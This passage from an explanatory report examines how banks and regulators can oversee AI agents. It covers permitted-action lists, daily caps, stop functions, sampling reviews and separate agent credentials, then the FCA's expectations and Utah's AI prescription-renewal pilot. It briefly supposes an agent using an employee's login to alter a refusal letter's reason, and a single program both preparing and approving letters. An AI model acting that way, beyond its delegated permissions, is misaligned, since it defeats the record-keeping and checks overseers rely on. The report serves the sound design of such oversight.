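Another argument is that nominal approval gives false comfort. A model's developers may test it less thoroughly because they know a person will check its outputs, while that person may approve them quickly, believing that somebody tested the model. Mills writes that it "will not be enough" for firms to say that a person remains in the loop. Firms need to settle that person's role, what information they see, when they can intervene and how the firm records a challenge. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker*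 (2026) takes this to mean that a human in the loop is not a safeguard in itself.

On this view, the managers who chose the system's design and limits should be accountable for them. If the fee agent can refund up to £50, the FCA can ask the manager why the limit is £50 and what happened to customers who were owed more. The manager can also change the limit, unlike the loan officer who had 63 seconds for each case.

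### What customers lose

The woman's car loan is a good test of this argument, because a limit on loan size or score would not have prevented the refusal. To catch the error, a person (or a program built for that purpose) had to compare the stranger's debt with her details. Two people approved the refusal without noticing the error, so removing their review would have made little difference to her, though it would have mattered a great deal if they had been reading the file properly.

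Customers also lose a person who can make an exception. For example, the bank's rules may not cover a man who missed two payments because he was in intensive care.

An agent that acts without approval can repeat an error many times before anyone checks. A fault in the agent affects every case of the same kind, while a careless loan officer gets only some of a day's cases wrong. Suppose the provider updates the fee agent at six on Friday evening, and the new version misreads joint accounts. If the agent handles 40 complaints an hour about joint accounts and nobody checks until nine on Monday morning, 2,520 customers will have had a decision based on a misread account. Mills warns that such harm could spread across several firms before anyone detects it, because firms share models and each may see only a faint sign of trouble.

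The two sides disagree mainly about where a person's time does most good, and less about who should be accountable. A person adds almost nothing by approving a £12 refund that the bank could correct next week. Mills expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and to keep stronger human control over actions that involve large sums or matter greatly to a customer.

That is a sensible division if the bank measures what is at stake for the customer and not only its own potential losses.

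### Limits that replace approval

A list of permitted actions limits what an agent can do. The fee agent may read an account's charges, write to the customer and pay a refund, but may not close an account or change an address. The bank should enforce the list in software that the agent cannot alter. If the bank only instructs the model not to refund more than £50, it relies on the model to comply, whereas a payment system can reject a larger refund whatever the model does.

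A single spending limit on an AI agent is rarely enough. If a bank caps each refund at £50, an agent that wrongly pays 10,000 refunds can still cost it £500,000. A daily limit of £5,000 would stop the agent after 100 refunds of £50. The bank also needs a cap for each customer, or the agent could pay one customer £200 as four refunds of £50. The most the bank can lose is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices, which is £15,000 over a three-day weekend.

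Spending caps protect the bank but not its customers. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds will never reach a cap, so the bank also needs an alert for sudden rises in refusals.

An automated insulin pump likewise needs a cap on each dose and another on the total over several hours, because doses that are safe separately can together lower a patient's blood sugar dangerously.

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. If the bank holds each refund for an hour after the agent approves it, an employee who spots a mistake in that time can cancel the payment. Other actions, such as transferring money to a fraudster or giving a patient a tablet, are hard or impossible to undo. For these, the bank or hospital should set tighter limits on the agent or continue to require a person's approval.

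Referral rules set out when the agent must pass a case to a person. The bank might require this whenever a customer mentions a death in the family, disputes the facts or asks to speak to someone. The bank should not rely only on the agent to report uncertainty, since a version that misreads joint accounts with high confidence will not flag them.

Every agent also needs a stop function, and someone on duty with the authority to use it. A manager who can be reached only in office hours is poorly placed to oversee an agent that works all night. After the agent is stopped, staff have to deal with the unfinished work. For example, 300 complaints may be half finished, some with a refund paid but no letter sent.

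People review a sample of the agent's finished cases. Suppose a reviewer reads 30 a day, chosen at random. If a new fault affects 5% of cases, the first day's sample has a 79% chance of including at least one faulty case. If the fault affects 0.5%, the chance is only 14%, and the bank needs about 20 days of samples to have a 95% chance of including one. The bank should set the agent's daily limits with that delay in mind, since they determine how much harm the agent can do in the meantime.

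### An identity for each agent

An agent needs an account before it can open a file or send a letter. The quickest solution is to let it use an employee's login, which destroys the record of who acted. Suppose employee 2114, the analyst who prepares refusal letters, lets an agent work under her login while she is at lunch, and the agent changes the reason in a letter. The bank could instead give the agent credentials of its own:

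| Question | Agent uses the analyst's login | Agent has its own credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed the letter? | Employee 2114 | Agent 31, acting for employee 2114 |
| What was it allowed to do? | Everything an analyst may do | Edit draft letters until 30 June |
| Who is responsible for the agent? | No entry | Employee 0450, a lending manager |
| How can the bank stop it? | Lock the analyst out as well | Withdraw agent 31's credentials |

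If the new reason is false, a bank with the first kind of record will ask the analyst to explain a change she never made. An analyst who made the mistake herself could also blame the agent, and the bank could not prove otherwise. The bank's validator could not find the other letters the agent had changed. The damage is worse if the agent also has an underwriter's login. The software would record two employees, and the four-eyes check would accept a letter that one program had both prepared and approved.

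An agent should never have a permission that the person who delegated the task lacks. Otherwise, a trainee who isn't allowed to approve loans could ask the agent to approve one. In the formal model of access roles, where a user can be a piece of software, the agent's permissions must be a subset of that person's, and usually a small one. When several employees share an agent, the software has to check each request against the permissions of whoever made it. If an employee changes jobs and loses a role, agents working on that employee's behalf must lose the permissions that came with it.

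The named owner has a different job from the person who delegates a task. The owner keeps the agent's limits up to date, receives the alarms and answers for how the agent works in general. If the owner leaves, the bank should suspend the agent until someone else takes over.

Customers' own agents are harder to identify, because the bank does not issue their credentials. Mills points out that Britain neither defines an agent's identity nor keeps a register of the companies that operate agents. When an agent applies for a loan on someone's behalf, the bank has no reliable way to tell it from an impostor. Technology and payment companies are developing their own identity schemes, but these are incompatible.

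Customer consent raises a similar difficulty. Under open banking, which lets people share their account data with other companies, a person has to click to approve. But an agent might act weeks after its owner gave an instruction, and at several firms. Mills wants customers to be able to grant authority with clear limits and withdraw it later, and wants firms to be able to verify that authority when the agent acts.

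Unclear liability could bring back approval of each step. Mills reasons that if a bank does not know who would pay for a loss caused by another company's agent, it will rationally ask the customer to confirm every action. Customers would then face the long queue of approvals that delegation was meant to remove.

### What the FCA expects of firms that use agents

The FCA's November page on AI agents covers several of these problems. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an agent whether they build it or buy it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The last requirement matters for the fee agent because a monthly sample is not a real-time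 control.

Firms must also prepare for customers who use an AI agent to act for them. They have to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's guidance for the public describes a similar choice between approving each transaction and letting an agent act within preset limits. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers. In the United States, SR 26-2 excludes AI agents, so banks there have less guidance.

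### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, that lets software renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

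A chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, changes in health and whether they have been taking the drug as prescribed. The system then looks for warning signs and dangerous drug combinations (Medical Economics, 2026). If it finds none, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If it finds something unusual or is uncertain, it refers the case to a clinician.

Utah limits its AI prescription renewal system mostly by listing what it may do. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation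 Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled or addictive drugs and any change to a patient's treatment, and requires checks on the patient's identity and existing prescription.

Physicians review the first decisions before the system may act alone, but accounts differ on how many. Medical Economics gives 250 renewals in each class of drug, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the first 250 patients. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals of one class, the true error rate for that class could still be about 1.2%. But if they reviewed only 250 patients across 192 drugs, they would see little more than one patient per drug on average and would learn almost nothing about most of the drugs.

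In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended about six or seven renewals that the physicians disagreed with. Without the review, those renewals would have gone to a pharmacy. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, such as a physician wanting a recent blood pressure reading first.

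Agreement is also a weak measure of safety, because physicians tend to defer to AI advice and the reviewers here worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the state's AI office has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare described these results, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said doctors remained in the loop, although "the AI is still doing all the work". The figures therefore don't measure what happens once physicians stop checking.

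The people who license Utah's doctors were unhappy with how the pilot began. The state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office in April, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that clinicians in charge of licensing felt blindsided. The board has a particular reason to care, because it can discipline doctors by taking away their licences but has no such power over software.

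In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on the system having access to the patient's existing health record before it renews a drug. The office compared the benefits of access with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription, which may not include the full record either.

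Suppose a system like this covered blood thinners, and the man with pneumonia asked it to renew his. He has a real prescription, and his discharge summary wrongly tells him to continue the drug, so he might well say that his medicines haven't changed. With access to the ward's notes, the system could find that his doctors had stopped the drug. If it could read only the summary, it would take an AI system's mistake as confirmation of his answer.
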